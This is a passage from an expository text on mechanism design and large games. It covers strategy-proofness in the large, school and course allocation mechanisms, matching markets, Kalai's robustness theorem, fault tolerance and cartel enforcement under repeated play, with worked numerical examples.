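So shading her bid gains her, on average, 19 dollars times the chance of being pivotal. In a pay-as-bid auction with the same bidders, a truthful bid earns her nothing, while a bid of 81 earns her 19 dollars whenever at most *n*/2 of the others bid 100, which happens slightly more than half the time.

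| Other bidders | Chance of being pivotal | Gain from bidding 81, uniform price (dollars) | Gain from bidding 81, pay-as-bid (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 1.51 | 10.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.15 | 9.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.015 | 9.51 |

The uniform-price auction is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L), while the pay-as-bid auction is manipulable in the large. But the uniform-price auction is not asymptotically strategy-proof, because a bidder who knew that exactly half of the others had bid 100 dollars could gain 19 dollars in a market of any size. Most SP-L mechanisms fail this stricter standard because of rare cases like this one.

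The gain would fall faster if the bids were less bunched, as in Satterthwaite and Williams's double auction. With fifty bonds and a hundred bidders whose values are spread evenly between 80 and 100 dollars, no bidder can expect to gain more than about a cent by shading their bid.

### Envy and influence

Checking a mechanism against every distribution would be laborious. Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 avoids this by showing that every envy-free mechanism is SP-L. A mechanism is envy-free if, whatever people report, nobody prefers what someone else receives, judged by the preferences she reported. For example, a uniform-price auction is envy-free because all bidders face the same price, so a truthful bidder would not swap places with any other bidder.

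The proof averages the two parts of the gain from a lie, adaptation and influence, over the distributions that might arise. Let *m̂* be the distribution of reports actually made, including her own. Let *P*(*m̂*) be its probability if she truthfully reports *t*, and *P′*(*m̂*) its probability if she reports *t′*. With *u*(*r*, *m̂*) again as her utility from what a person who reports *r* receives, her expected gain is

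Σ *P*(*m̂*)[*u*(*t′*, *m̂*) − *u*(*t*, *m̂*)] + Σ [*P′*(*m̂*) − *P*(*m̂*)] *u*(*t′*, *m̂*).

The first sum measures how much she envies people who report *t′*, with the distribution held fixed. In an envy-free mechanism, it can be positive only because of cases in which nobody else reports *t′*, and the probability of such cases falls exponentially as the market grows.

The second sum is what she gains by making some distributions more likely and others less so. To bound it, Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, compare the two probabilities directly:

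*P′*(*m̂*)/*P*(*m̂*) = [*m̂*(*t′*)/*m*(*t′*)] / [*m̂*(*t*)/*m*(*t*)].

Suppose there are two equally likely types and 10,000 people. The actual share of each type typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. If *t′* has 50.5% of the reports and *t* has 49.5%, the ratio is about 1.02, so her lie makes this distribution only 2% more likely. Her lie changes the odds of more lopsided distributions by more, but these seldom occur. Azevedo and Budish add up the changes over all distributions and find that the total falls at least as fast as *n*^(−1/2+ε), for any ε above zero. The gain from lying in an envy-free mechanism therefore falls at least that fast.

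With two equally likely types, the total is exactly twice the chance of a tie, or about 1.6/√*n*. Her gain from influence is at most half the total, because utility lies between 0 and 1 and any probability that some distributions gain is lost by others. This bound of about 0.8/√*n* equals the chance of being pivotal in the bridge vote, so no mechanism can give her more influence in this setting than a majority vote does. In the valley, a lone deviator's gain fell much faster, like 1/*n*², because a farmer's sales changed the price smoothly, but Theorem 1 also covers mechanisms in which a single report can flip the whole outcome.

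Many mechanisms are not quite envy-free because they break ties by lottery, and a child with a poor lottery number may envy one with a better number. A mechanism is envy-free but for tie-breaking if nobody envies a person with a worse number, and Theorem 1 shows that such a mechanism is still SP-L. Everyone has the same chance of a good number before the draw, so there could be large envy only if the draw favoured one type over another.

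To bound the gain from lying, Azevedo and Budish divide the lottery numbers into *K* equal bands. A person likes her own outcome at least as much as that of anyone of the other type in the band below hers. If both types are spread evenly over the bands, only people in the other type's top band have no counterpart in a higher band, and average envy is at most 3/*K*. As the market grows, the numbers spread more evenly, so *K* can rise almost as fast as the fourth root of the number of people of the rarer type. The bound on the gain from lying is therefore of order *n*^(−1/4+ε).

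These rates are slow. If we ignore the constants and ε, *n*^(−1/2) falls to 0.01 with 10,000 people, while *n*^(−1/4) takes 100 million. But these are upper bounds, and particular mechanisms do better. In the probabilistic serial mechanism, people "eat" shares of their favourite available object at equal speed, and each person's share of an object becomes their chance of receiving it. Kojima and Manea proved in 2010 that truth-telling under this mechanism becomes exactly optimal when there are enough copies of each object.

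Theorem 1 also has the awkward implication that every anonymous voting rule is SP-L, as long as the stakes for each voter do not grow with the electorate, because an election gives everyone the same winner and so nobody can envy anybody else. Yet under plurality rule, a voter whose favourite is certain to finish third may help herself by voting for her second choice if that candidate is one of the two leaders, while voting for her favourite cannot help her. The gain and the loss from lying both vanish in a large electorate, so SP-L gives her no reason to be truthful. SP-L is more persuasive where the loss from lying does not vanish. In a large uniform-price auction, for example, a bidder who understates her value too much fails to win a bond she wanted.

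### Evidence from auctions, schools and courses

Azevedo and Budish use this test to classify well-known mechanisms. Uniform-price auctions, double auctions and the Walrasian mechanism are SP-L. Pay-as-bid auctions and several mechanisms for allocating school and course places are manipulable in the large. For every mechanism in the second group, they found evidence that people misreport in practice and that the misreporting harms efficiency or fairness.

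Government bond auctions come closest to a direct comparison. In the studies that Azevedo and Budish review, bidders shade their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but negligibly in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. The general bounds guarantee very little at that size, so the incentive to shade seems to fall much sooner than they guarantee. Milton Friedman argued for uniform pricing because bidders would not need to be specialists, and Malvey and Archibald found that participation broadened after the US Treasury adopted it in the 1990s. Brenner and colleagues found that countries with uniform-price auctions score better on ease of doing business, but the correlation could easily have other causes.

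The Boston mechanism, which many cities have used to assign children to public schools, works in rounds. In the first round, each school admits children who ranked it first, in lottery order, until its places run out. Children without a place then try their second choice, and so on. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”*, give an example with two schools, A and B, each with room for a sixth of the children. Two thirds of the families prefer A and one third prefer B. If everyone is truthful, both schools fill up in the first round. A child who ranks A first gets in with probability 1/4, while a child who ranks B first gets in with probability 1/2. A family that prefers A, but values a place at B more than half as much, therefore does better by ranking B first. The family only needs to know that A is popular, and its incentive to lie does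 not shrink as the number of children grows.

In Boston, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that some parents understood this and ranked a less popular school high. Others did not, and wasted their top ranks on popular schools that they had almost no chance of getting. Some of their children got into none of the schools on their list.

Harvard Business School's course draft creates a similar problem. Students submit a ranking of courses, and a computer picks for them in turn, one course per round, reversing the order after every round. Suppose each student takes two of four courses, A to D, and each course has room for two thirds of the students. A third of the students rank them A, B, C, D, another third B, A, C, D, and the last third A, C, D, B. Course A fills up around the end of the first round, but B has places until late in the second. A student who likes B best and A next gets B and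 C if she is truthful, but A and B if she ranks A first.

Budish and Cantillon compared the rankings that Harvard students submitted with their true preferences. They found that students often misreported and that this left them worse off overall than if everybody had told the truth. Students would also have done better if they had all misreported optimally, so some were evidently making mistakes. These mistakes count against relying on Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which assumes that people work out their best response.

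Other business schools let students bid for courses with a fixed budget of points. If a student likes three courses equally and has 90 points, a truthful bid would be 30 on each. If each course requires at least 60 points, she gets none of them, although she could have got any one by bidding all 90 points on it. Budish found that some students did get none of the courses they bid for.

In 2013 the Wharton School replaced a course-allocation mechanism that was manipulable in the large with one that is SP-L. The new mechanism gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, with small random differences, and searches for prices at which demand approximately matches the available places. It then assigns each student the schedule she can afford that ranks highest under her reported preferences. Wharton told students in its training material, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you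 are only one of 1600 students)." Administrators had worried that the old mechanism was easy to manipulate, but they were not concerned that the new one was SP-L rather than fully strategy-proof. The evidence that it succeeded in its first two years comes from student surveys and administrators' reports, which are weaker evidence of honest reporting than a comparison with students' true preferences would be.

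Good incentives do not guarantee truthful reports. Some US medical students surveyed by Rees-Jones said they had misreported their preferences to the national clearinghouse for hospital posts, although truth-telling is a dominant strategy for them. Rees-Jones attributes this partly to students misunderstanding their situation. Laboratory subjects also misreport under strategy-proof rules, but much less than under rules that are easy to manipulate, and less still when it is obvious why lying cannot help. Since an exact guarantee does not convince everyone, an approximate one will not either. The Wharton training may therefore have mattered as well as the mechanism.

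### Building an SP-L mechanism from an equilibrium

A designer may like a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes but not want participants to have to calculate how to lie. Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 2 shows how to keep those outcomes without requiring that calculation. Participants report their types to a new mechanism, which computes the distribution of these reports. Each participant's proxy agent then plays the original mechanism, using the equilibrium strategy for that distribution.

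Suppose that, for the two schools above, every family that prefers A values a place at B at 80% of a place at A. In equilibrium, one in six of these families ranks B first. Five ninths of all families then rank A first, each with a 30% chance of a place there, and four ninths rank B first, each with a 37.5% chance. Since 80% of 37.5 is 30, families that prefer A do equally well with either ranking. Under the new mechanism, families report their preferences, including how strongly they hold them, and B is ranked first on behalf of a random one in six of those who prefer A. These families no longer gain by pretending to prefer B, because the rankings submitted for them are already based on the odds at each school.

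The revelation principle also lets a designer build equilibrium strategies into a mechanism. But if the equilibrium depends on the distribution of types, the designer has to know that distribution beforehand. With Azevedo and Budish's proxies, the mechanism instead estimates the distribution from the reports. One person's report hardly affects the estimate in a large market, so her proxy uses a strategy close to her best response whether she lies or not, and lying only makes the proxy act on the wrong preferences.

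This argument requires the equilibrium to be continuous. In a large market, a small change in the distribution for which the proxies compute their strategies must change each person's outcome only slightly. Otherwise a single report could sharply change how all the proxies behave, and the person who sent it would again have influence. Azevedo and Budish show that the Boston mechanism satisfies this condition, and they prove a weaker version of the theorem for equilibria that jump only at knife-edge distributions. A designer who insists on SP-L in a large market therefore gives up little that was achievable in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, unless the outcomes depended very sensitively on participants' beliefs.

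### Large matching markets

Markets that match doctors with hospitals pose a further difficulty, because both sides have preferences and each hospital is different. In Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm, each doctor first applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of posts, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply. The resulting match is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy for the doctors, but a hospital can sometimes gain by lying.

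Suppose two hospitals, X and Y, have one post each. Doctor 1 prefers X and doctor 2 prefers Y, while X prefers doctor 2 and Y prefers doctor 1. If all are truthful, both doctors get their first choice. Now suppose X falsely declares doctor 1 unacceptable. Doctor 1 then applies to Y, which takes her and rejects doctor 2. Doctor 2 then applies to X, so the chain of rejections that X started gives it the doctor it prefers.

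Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, asked how often such a chain would return to the hospital that started it. In their model the number of hospitals grows, but each doctor lists no more than a fixed number of them. Many posts therefore stay vacant, and a chain ends when a rejected doctor applies for one. As a rough illustration, suppose each rejected doctor applies at random to one of 1,000 hospitals, 100 of which have vacancies. At every step the chain is then a hundred times more likely to end at a vacancy than to return to its origin, so it returns about 1% of the time. Kojima and Pathak proved that the expected share of hospitals able to gain by lying, when everyone else is truthful, tends to zero. For truthful reporting by everyone to be an approximate equilibrium, they also require the market to be thick enough that vacancies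 are not confined to a few unpopular hospitals.

Azevedo and Budish reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They sort participants into a fixed number of groups, such as hospitals with the same characteristics, and let the number in each group grow. Participants can misreport their preferences but not their group. Deferred acceptance with a tie-breaking lottery produces a stable match, so no one envies a member of her own group who has a worse lottery number. The mechanism is therefore envy-free but for tie-breaking within groups, which makes it SP-L. Azevedo and Budish assume many interchangeable participants in each group, whereas Kojima and Pathak allow every hospital to be unique but assume short preference lists.

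Alvin Roth's surveys of labour market clearinghouses found that deferred acceptance worked well in practice and that priority matching, which first pairs up participants who rank each other highly, worked badly. Roth emphasizes that priority matching is unstable when people are truthful, while Azevedo and Budish emphasize that it is manipulable in the large. Deferred acceptance is both stable when people are truthful and strategy-proof in the large, so the record of these clearinghouses cannot show which property mattered more.

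### Stronger guarantees

Recent work has looked for guarantees beyond SP-L. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that SP-L limits each person's gain from lying but does not ensure that telling the truth is exactly optimal for any fraction of the participants. If everyone has a small incentive to lie, many may do so, and even a small fraction of misreports could make the outcome differ substantially from the theory's prediction. The same objection applies to asymptotic strategy-proofness.

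Their alternative, uniform strategy-proofness, requires that in a large market, with probability close to one, truth-telling is a dominant strategy for all participants at once. The probability comes from randomization inside the mechanism. Their mechanism for allocating bundles of goods, such as courses, gives people random budgets of tokens from the same distribution. It counts how many people report each type, rounds each count up to the next point on a grid, and computes prices from the rounded counts. The grid has a random starting point, so nobody can know where the rounding thresholds lie. If no single report would change a rounded count, nobody can affect the prices, and everyone does best by telling the truth.

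The guarantee depends on how coarse the grid is. With *τ* types and *n* people, Nguyen and colleagues set the distance between grid points at about *τ*√*n*. As long as at least two people report each type, the chance that anybody could change the rounding is then at most 2/√*n*, or 2% with 10,000 people. But with four types, the grid points in a market of that size are 400 apart, so the mechanism may treat a group of 2,500 people as if it had almost 2,900, and prices come out too high. With a million people, the error is at most 1.6% for a group of average size. But the error grows quickly with the number of types. With a hundred, the distance between grid points is as large as the average group even in a market of 100 million. The mechanism is therefore most convincing where people's preferences fall into a few broad classes.

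*How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (2026) obtains a related guarantee for online matching, where the mechanism must match participants as they arrive. It adapts the solution of a large-market problem to construct a mechanism that is strategy-proof with arbitrarily high probability.

Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, strengthen SP-L in another direction by making truthful reporting nearly optimal against the actual reports, not just on average. The designer specifies a limiting economy in advance, including the share of each type and the resources per person, and chooses an efficient and envy-free target allocation for it. The designer then uses this target to derive a fixed weight for each type's welfare. The mechanism maximizes weighted welfare according to the reports and breaks ties by picking the solution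 closest to the target. If the market is large and the reports are close to the limiting economy, changing one report moves the resulting lotteries only slightly, so even a participant who knew all the other reports could gain very little by lying. Unlike SP-L, this approach requires the designer to know roughly what the population will look like before anyone reports.

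## Kalai's robustness of large games to revisions, commitments and order of play

A participant in Azevedo and Budish's model reports once, without seeing anyone else's report. In many real situations, people can watch what others do, change their minds, talk, or commit publicly before the rest have chosen. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proved that in a broad class of games with many players, an equilibrium of the game where everyone moves at once remains an approximate equilibrium when players move in turn, revise their choices, communicate or commit.

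### Why the rules of play usually matter

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the sides match and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. If they show their coins simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If the second player sees the first player's coin before choosing, she can win every time, so she should stop choosing at random.

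Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, imagines a game whose only instruction is to visit a website before the end of the week and click on a choice. The instruction doesn't specify who moves first, who can observe whom, or whether people can sign binding agreements. Analysts often don't know such details, but in a small game the equilibrium may depend on them.

In the main example in the 2002 draft of Kalai's *Large Robust Games*, every buyer chooses computer I or computer M. Each is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the others, and knows only her own preference. Her payoff is 0.9 times the share of the other buyers who choose the same computer, plus 0.1 if she buys the one she prefers.

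If everybody buys their favourite computer, each buyer expects to match half of the others whichever one she chooses, so her favourite is better by 0.1. Buying one's favourite is therefore an equilibrium at any population size, as long as everyone chooses at once. It is no longer an equilibrium when two buyers choose in turn. A second buyer who prefers I but has seen the first buy M gets 0.1 from buying I and 0.9 from buying M. If a thousand buyers had each bought their favourite before her, she would almost always see a nearly even split and still prefer to buy her own.

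### Semi-anonymous games and their extensive versions

Kalai's theorem is about semi-anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on her own type and action, and on the other players only through the empirical distribution of their types and actions. Each player may have her own payoff function and her own probabilities of being each type. Players can also have different roles. If some players are certain to be of type "seller" and the rest of type "buyer", a seller's payoff can depend on what the buyers do and ignore the other sellers. But the number of types has to stay finite as the population grows, so not every player can have a separate role.

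An extensive version of a simultaneous game is any finite game, played in stages by people who remember what they knew and did, that meets four conditions:

- Chance assigns the types with the same probabilities as in the original game, and every player learns at least her own type.
- Every player chooses an action at least once. If she gets opportunities to revise it, her last choice counts.
- At each turn, players may also make other moves, such as sending a message, asking for information, making a commitment or deciding who moves next.
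- The payoffs are those of the original game for the players' types and final actions.

A player carries her strategy over from the simultaneous game to an extensive version by choosing an action at her first turn with the same probabilities and never revising it. An equilibrium is extensively robust if the strategies carried over this way form a Nash equilibrium of every extensive version.

Large games satisfy an approximate form of this condition, defined by two small numbers, ε and ρ. An equilibrium is (ε, ρ) robust if, in every extensive version, play has probability at most ρ of ever reaching a point where some player could raise her expected payoff by more than ε by changing her plan. The bound ρ applies to all players and all points in the game together, however long the game lasts.

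The theorem needs three assumptions besides semi-anonymity:

- There are finitely many possible types and actions.
- The players' types are independent of one another.
- Payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, are uniformly equicontinuous in the empirical distribution. That is, for every ε above zero there is a δ above zero such that, in games of every size, a change of less than δ in the distribution of the others' types and actions changes no player's payoff by ε or more.

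Then for every ε above zero there are constants *A* and *B*, with *B* below 1, such that every equilibrium of every game in the family with *m* or more players is (ε, *A*·*B*ᵐ) robust. The probability that any player can ever gain more than ε by deviating therefore falls exponentially with the number of players.

### Little to regret

The first of the proof's two steps is that players in a large game will almost certainly have little to regret, even after they learn everyone's type and action. This step comes from Kalai (2001), *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*.

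The reason is that the others' behaviour is predictable in the aggregate. Types are independent and players randomize independently, so the empirical distribution is an average over *n* independent draws. Let *K* be the number of possible combinations of type and action. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, the probability that any combination's share is more than δ away from its expected share is at most

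2*K*·exp(−2δ²*n*).

Call an outcome typical if all the shares are within δ of what one would expect. Because payoffs are equicontinuous, the gain from switching between two given actions is almost the same at all typical outcomes. Let *η* be the most by which it can differ. Now suppose that at one typical outcome a player finds that she could have gained *r* by choosing another action. The same switch would then have gained her at least *r* − *η* at every other typical outcome. At an atypical outcome, it would have cost her at most 1. If *q* is the probability of an atypical outcome given her own type and action, switching would have an expected gain of at least

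(*r* − *η*)(1 − *q*) − *q*.

Her equilibrium action is a best response, so this cannot be positive. It follows that *r* is at most *η* + *q*/(1 − *q*), and both terms are small when δ is small and *n* is large. Significant regret can therefore arise only at atypical outcomes.

With two types and two actions, *K* is 4. If δ is 0.05, the bound on the probability of an atypical outcome is 5.4% with 1,000 players and 0.04% with 2,000. Halving the tolerance δ quadruples the number of players needed for the same bound.

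In the computer game, suppose a buyer has bought her favourite computer, and a share *s* of the others turn out to have bought the same one. She gets 0.1 + 0.9*s*, and would have got 0.9(1 − *s*) from the other computer. She regrets her choice only if *s* is below 4/9, which is 1/18 less than the expected half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that either computer's share among *n* other buyers falls below 4/9 is at most 2·exp(−2*n*/18²) = 2·exp(−*n*/162).

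| Other buyers | Hoeffding bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 100% | 27% |
| 500 | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.04% |
| 2,000 | 0.0009% | 0.00006% |

The bound is useless with only a hundred other buyers, and regret is in fact common at that size. Regret becomes practically impossible once the population reaches a few thousand.

### From hindsight to every extensive version

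The second step extends this to games with any order of moves and any flow of information. It works because players who follow their carried-over strategies do not react to another player's deviation. Those who have already chosen do not revise, and those who have yet to choose use their original probabilities whatever they have seen. A player therefore cannot change the distribution of the others' final choices by moving early, making an announcement or committing herself. She can gain only by choosing an action better suited to that distribution.

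Suppose that 1,001 people buy computers one after another, and the first nine all choose M. The tenth buyer prefers I. In a small market, the earlier choices could give her reason to choose M too. But here she expects the remaining 991 buyers to split evenly, so about 49.6% of the other 1,000 will end up with I, well above the 4/9 she needs to stay with I. A buyer who prefers I would want to switch only after a far more lopsided start, such as the first 112 buyers all choosing M.

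A player who would rarely regret her action if she had full information may still be tempted to change it when she has partial information. Kalai gives the example of a parent who decides not to insure a child's car. The parent will probably never learn of an accident, and so will probably never seriously regret the decision. But the child may well come home late one night, and while waiting, the parent will wish he had bought the insurance.

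Kalai deals with this by allowing a slightly larger incentive. Let *ρ* be an upper bound on the probability that a given player would, with full hindsight, regret her action by more than ε. Suppose that at some point in an extensive version she could gain more than ε + ζ by changing her plan, where ζ is also small. Since the others don't react, she may as well pick a single new action and keep it. That action gains her at most 1 at outcomes where she would have regretted her original action by more than ε, and at most ε at all other outcomes. Given what she knows at that point, the probability of such regret must therefore exceed ζ. Play can reach such points with probability at most *ρ*/ζ, since otherwise she would regret her action by more than ε with probability above *ρ*. The probability that any of the *n* players reaches such a point is then at most *nρ*/ζ, which still goes to zero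 as *n* grows because *ρ* falls exponentially with *n*.

It does raise the number of players required. In the computer game with ε = 0 and ζ = 0.05, the bound *nρ*/ζ is far above 1 when there are 1,000 other buyers, so it is uninformative. With 3,000 other buyers, the probability that anyone, in any extensive version, ever has an incentive of more than 0.05 to deviate is at most about 0.1%.

### When one player's choice matters at any size

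Equicontinuity is a stronger assumption than it may seem. In another of Kalai's examples, player 1 is an expert who is equally likely to prefer computer I or M, and gets 1 for buying the one he prefers. Each of the others gets 1 for matching the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses at once, it is an equilibrium for the expert to buy what he prefers and for the others to choose at random. Afterwards, about half of the others wish they had chosen differently. If the expert moves first and the others see his choice, they should all copy him. So the equilibrium is not robust, however many buyers there are.

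This game is semi-anonymous, with two types of expert and one type of non-expert, but its payoffs are not equicontinuous. When player 1 changes from one type of expert to the other and buys accordingly, the distribution of types and actions changes by only 1/*n*, while everyone else's payoff changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so no single δ works for games of every size.

The theorem assumes that no individual has much influence on anyone else's payoff, and shows that nobody can gain such influence by moving first, revealing information or making a commitment, provided that the others don't change their behaviour.

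Payoffs can also jump without an expert. In the earlier uniform-price auction, a bidder who bid 100 dollars would afterwards wish she had bid 81 if exactly half of her rivals had bid 100. The probability of this falls only at the rate 1/√*n*, much more slowly than Kalai's bound, because the expected share of high bids is exactly the share at which the price jumps.

If each rival is more likely to make one of the two bids than the other, the probability of an exact split falls exponentially with the number of rivals. This fits Kalai's remark that payoffs need to be continuous only near the expected play. It is even enough that the others' types and actions have little effect on which action is best for a player, however much they affect her payoff.

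### Approximate Nash equilibrium without subgame perfection

Robustness in Kalai's sense means that players have little to gain by deviating from what actually happens. Their plans need not be sensible at points that play never reaches. Subgame perfection is stricter because it requires each player's plan to be a best response after every possible history, including those that could only follow someone's deviation.

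No equilibrium can always meet the stricter standard, as the battle of the sexes shows. A man and a woman both want to buy the same computer, but he prefers I and she prefers M. The only subgame perfect outcome is that both choose I if he moves first, and that both choose M if she does. Both choosing I is still a Nash equilibrium when she moves first, but it depends on his plan to choose I even if she has chosen M, which he would then have no reason to carry out.

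Kalai then considers a million women who choose one after another, followed by a million men. Each woman gets the share of the population that she matches if she chooses M, and 0.9 times that share if she chooses I. For the men, the factor of 0.9 applies to M instead. By backward induction, the only subgame perfect outcome is again that everyone chooses M. If all before him have chosen M, the last man will choose M too. The man before him can foresee this, and so on back to the first woman.

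But suppose that everyone expects everyone else to choose I. The first woman gets 0.9 if she also chooses I, so choosing M is better for her only if more than 90% of the population, or 1.8 million people, end up choosing M. For that to happen, the people after her must not only be rational but also count on one another's rationality, through a chain of over a million people. If everyone after her sticks to I, a woman gains by choosing M only when about 947,000 women before her have already done so. (Kalai puts the number at a million or more, which is slightly too high for these payoffs.) The equilibrium in which everyone chooses I is therefore not subgame perfect, but it fails only in subgames that follow deviations by hundreds of thousands of people.

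### New equilibria in the richer game

The theorem guarantees that the equilibria of the simultaneous game survive in its extensive versions, but an extensive version may also have other equilibria, as Kalai (2005) points out in *Partially-Specified Large Games*.

Suppose that 1,001 people buy computers in turn and everyone can see the first purchase. The first buyer chooses her favourite, and the others plan to copy her whatever happens in between. A follower who copies her gets at least 0.9, and one who doesn't gets at most 0.1. This plan is a Nash equilibrium in which one person's taste determines what a thousand others buy. If the first buyer prefers I, 445 of her followers would have to choose M before another one wanted to join them, so upsetting this plan would also take many deviations. The plan has no counterpart in the simultaneous game, where nobody can see the first purchase.

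The followers don't suffer from this influence. In the favourite-computer equilibrium, each buyer gets about 0.55 on average. When everyone copies the first buyer, she gets 1 and the others get 0.95 on average.

Kalai describes another such equilibrium, in which buyers can delegate their choice to an outsider who wants all delegators to have the same computer. Everyone reports their preference to him, and he buys the more popular computer for all of them. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody delegates and everyone buys their favourite.

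A person who moves early in a large population therefore has no influence if the others ignore her, but may have a great deal if they have settled on following her. Kalai's theorem shows that, under his assumptions, ignoring her is always a viable convention. The same applies to opponent shaping, which we can read as an extensive version of the game in which one agent acts early to make the others react.

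Kalai gives one reason to favor the equilibria of the simultaneous game. That game is one of its own extensive versions, so only its equilibria can be present in every version. An analyst who does not know the rules can therefore rely on these equilibria being available. But Kalai adds that which equilibrium people play depends on other considerations, such as which one stands out to them.

Because every equilibrium survives, a reformer cannot destroy a bad one if she can add stages, messages and advisers to a large game but cannot remove any of people's options or change their payoffs. She can only try to make the bad equilibrium less appealing than a better one. Kalai suggests that this may help explain why inefficient languages, measurement systems and keyboard layouts persist.

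### Outsiders and market prices

Kalai's later papers strengthen the result to a property called structural robustness. The richer game may include any number of outsiders, such as an adviser or someone who sets the rules, and the original players must still have little to gain by deviating, whatever the outsiders do. The original players may also carry out their strategies in more ways. For example, a buyer who meant to choose I may do anything that is certain to leave her with I. The assumptions of the theorem are essentially the same.

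Kalai's robustness result bears on price taking. In one of his market games, each trader owns either an apple or a banana, and all traders decide at the same time whether to keep their fruit or offer it for the other kind. With 199 bananas and 99 apples on offer, the price of an apple is (199 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 2 bananas. In a small market, traders who learn the price will often want to trade again. In a large one, they can predict it accurately from the probabilities of the different types, so they have little reason to change their minds, even if they watch the price form. Traders therefore act as if they took the price as given, although the model does not assume that they do.

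### Players who make mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but this is not guaranteed if several others make mistakes or collude. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, show that large games have some natural resistance to both. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, even if up to *t* others behave arbitrarily, as long as the rest keep to their strategies. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) studies whether such equilibria exist, following Nash's approach to existence.

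The largest possible *t* depends on the game's strategic sensitivity, the most that one player's action can change another player's payoff. This sensitivity is 0.9/*n* in the computer game with *n* other buyers. According to *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021), every equilibrium of a game with low sensitivity tolerates a number of faulty players proportional to *n*. If a game is anonymous but may have high sensitivity, at least one of its equilibria tolerates a number proportional to √*n*.

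In the favourite-computer equilibrium with 1,000 other buyers, a buyer who prefers I would still do best to buy I if 111 of the others insisted on M against their own tastes, but not if 112 did. In the equilibrium where everyone buys I regardless of taste, 445 buyers would have to defect to M before anyone else wanted to follow. Gradwohl and Kalai call the number of defectors needed the defection index, and a higher index indicates a more viable equilibrium.

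For both equilibria, the number of players needed to upset the equilibrium grows in proportion to the population. A single buyer's ability to upset the favourite-computer equilibrium vanishes as the population grows, but a ninth of the buyers acting together can upset it however many buyers there are. The cartel of farmers likewise kept its power over the price however large the valley was.

### Relaxing anonymity and independence

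Deb and Kalai (2015), in *Stability in large Bayesian games with heterogeneous players*, showed that equilibria can be nearly free of hindsight regret even without anonymity and with infinitely many types and actions. Gradwohl and Kalai explain that the result instead requires low strategic sensitivity. For example, if people care only about what their neighbours in a social network do, the game is not anonymous, because it matters who does what. But if everyone has many neighbours, no single person has much effect on anyone, and the result still holds. Since freedom from regret in large games implies structural robustness, the result also extends to changes in the order of play.

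A weaker guarantee still holds when sensitivity is high. Gradwohl and Reingold proved in 2010 that players in any large game with finitely many actions and independent types gain little from seeing the types and actions of a small enough random subset of the others. In the expert example, a buyer who sees the choices of ten random people out of a thousand has a 1% chance of seeing the expert's.

The independence assumption is harder to drop. Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate this with a game in which people choose between staying at home, which is worth 0.5, and going out, which is worth 1 minus the share of others who are out. A television programme that evening is equally likely to be good or bad. Two thirds of the people know which it is, and go out only if it is bad. The remaining third do not care about television and do not know which it is. If the programme is good, at most about a third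 of the population goes out, and the uninformed third would prefer to be out. If it is bad, at least two thirds go out, and the uninformed third would prefer to be at home. Whatever they choose, they have a 50% chance of regretting it by at least about 1/6, however large the population is.

Nobody in this example noticeably influences the crowd. The regret comes from a common cause that moves most people in the same direction, and adding more people does not average it out. Robustness can therefore fail even if every individual is negligible. Some forms of dependence between types are harmless. For example, pairwise independence is enough for robustness. In a series with daily episodes of similar quality, people can also learn from past crowds. Kalai and Shmaya argue that after enough days they predict the next crowd so well that hindsight regret disappears.

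The theorem does not cover repeated play. An extensive version ends in one set of final actions, and these determine the payoffs as in the original game. If people play the same game twice and add up their payoffs, what they do the first time can change how others treat them the second time. Equilibria in which players reward or punish one another for earlier behaviour are therefore outside the theorem, and Gradwohl and Kalai list repeated games among the open problems.

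## Rewards and punishments when each agent is one of many

Repeated play, which Kalai's theorem does not cover, could restore the influence a single agent loses in a large population. Whether it does depends mainly on how precisely the other agents can observe her.

### How repetition restores influence

In the farmers' cartel, when the valley has very many farmers, each sells 8 tonnes at 16 dollars a tonne and earns 96 dollars a season. A farmer who breaks the agreement barely moves the price, so she does best by selling 16 tonnes, which earns her 128 dollars.

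Now let there be a harvest every year, and suppose that once anybody has cheated, all farmers go back to price taking and earn 72 dollars a season from then on. Cheating brings in 32 dollars once and costs 24 dollars in every later season. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a farmer puts on next season's profit relative to this season's. All later seasons together then count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, so she keeps to the agreement if

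32 ≤ 24·δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 4/7. The condition is the same for ten thousand farmers as for a million. Her sales still have a weight of only 1/*n* in the price, but they now determine what all the others do next.

Folk theorems generalize this reasoning. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) sets out the standard version, in which everyone observes every action. If the players are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. Some of these equilibria are coercive, since a group can make one member bear most of the cost of a project by threatening to treat her even worse if she refuses. Wolitzky notes that the patience required need not rise with the number of players, but he finds it hard to imagine a large community in which everyone sees everything.

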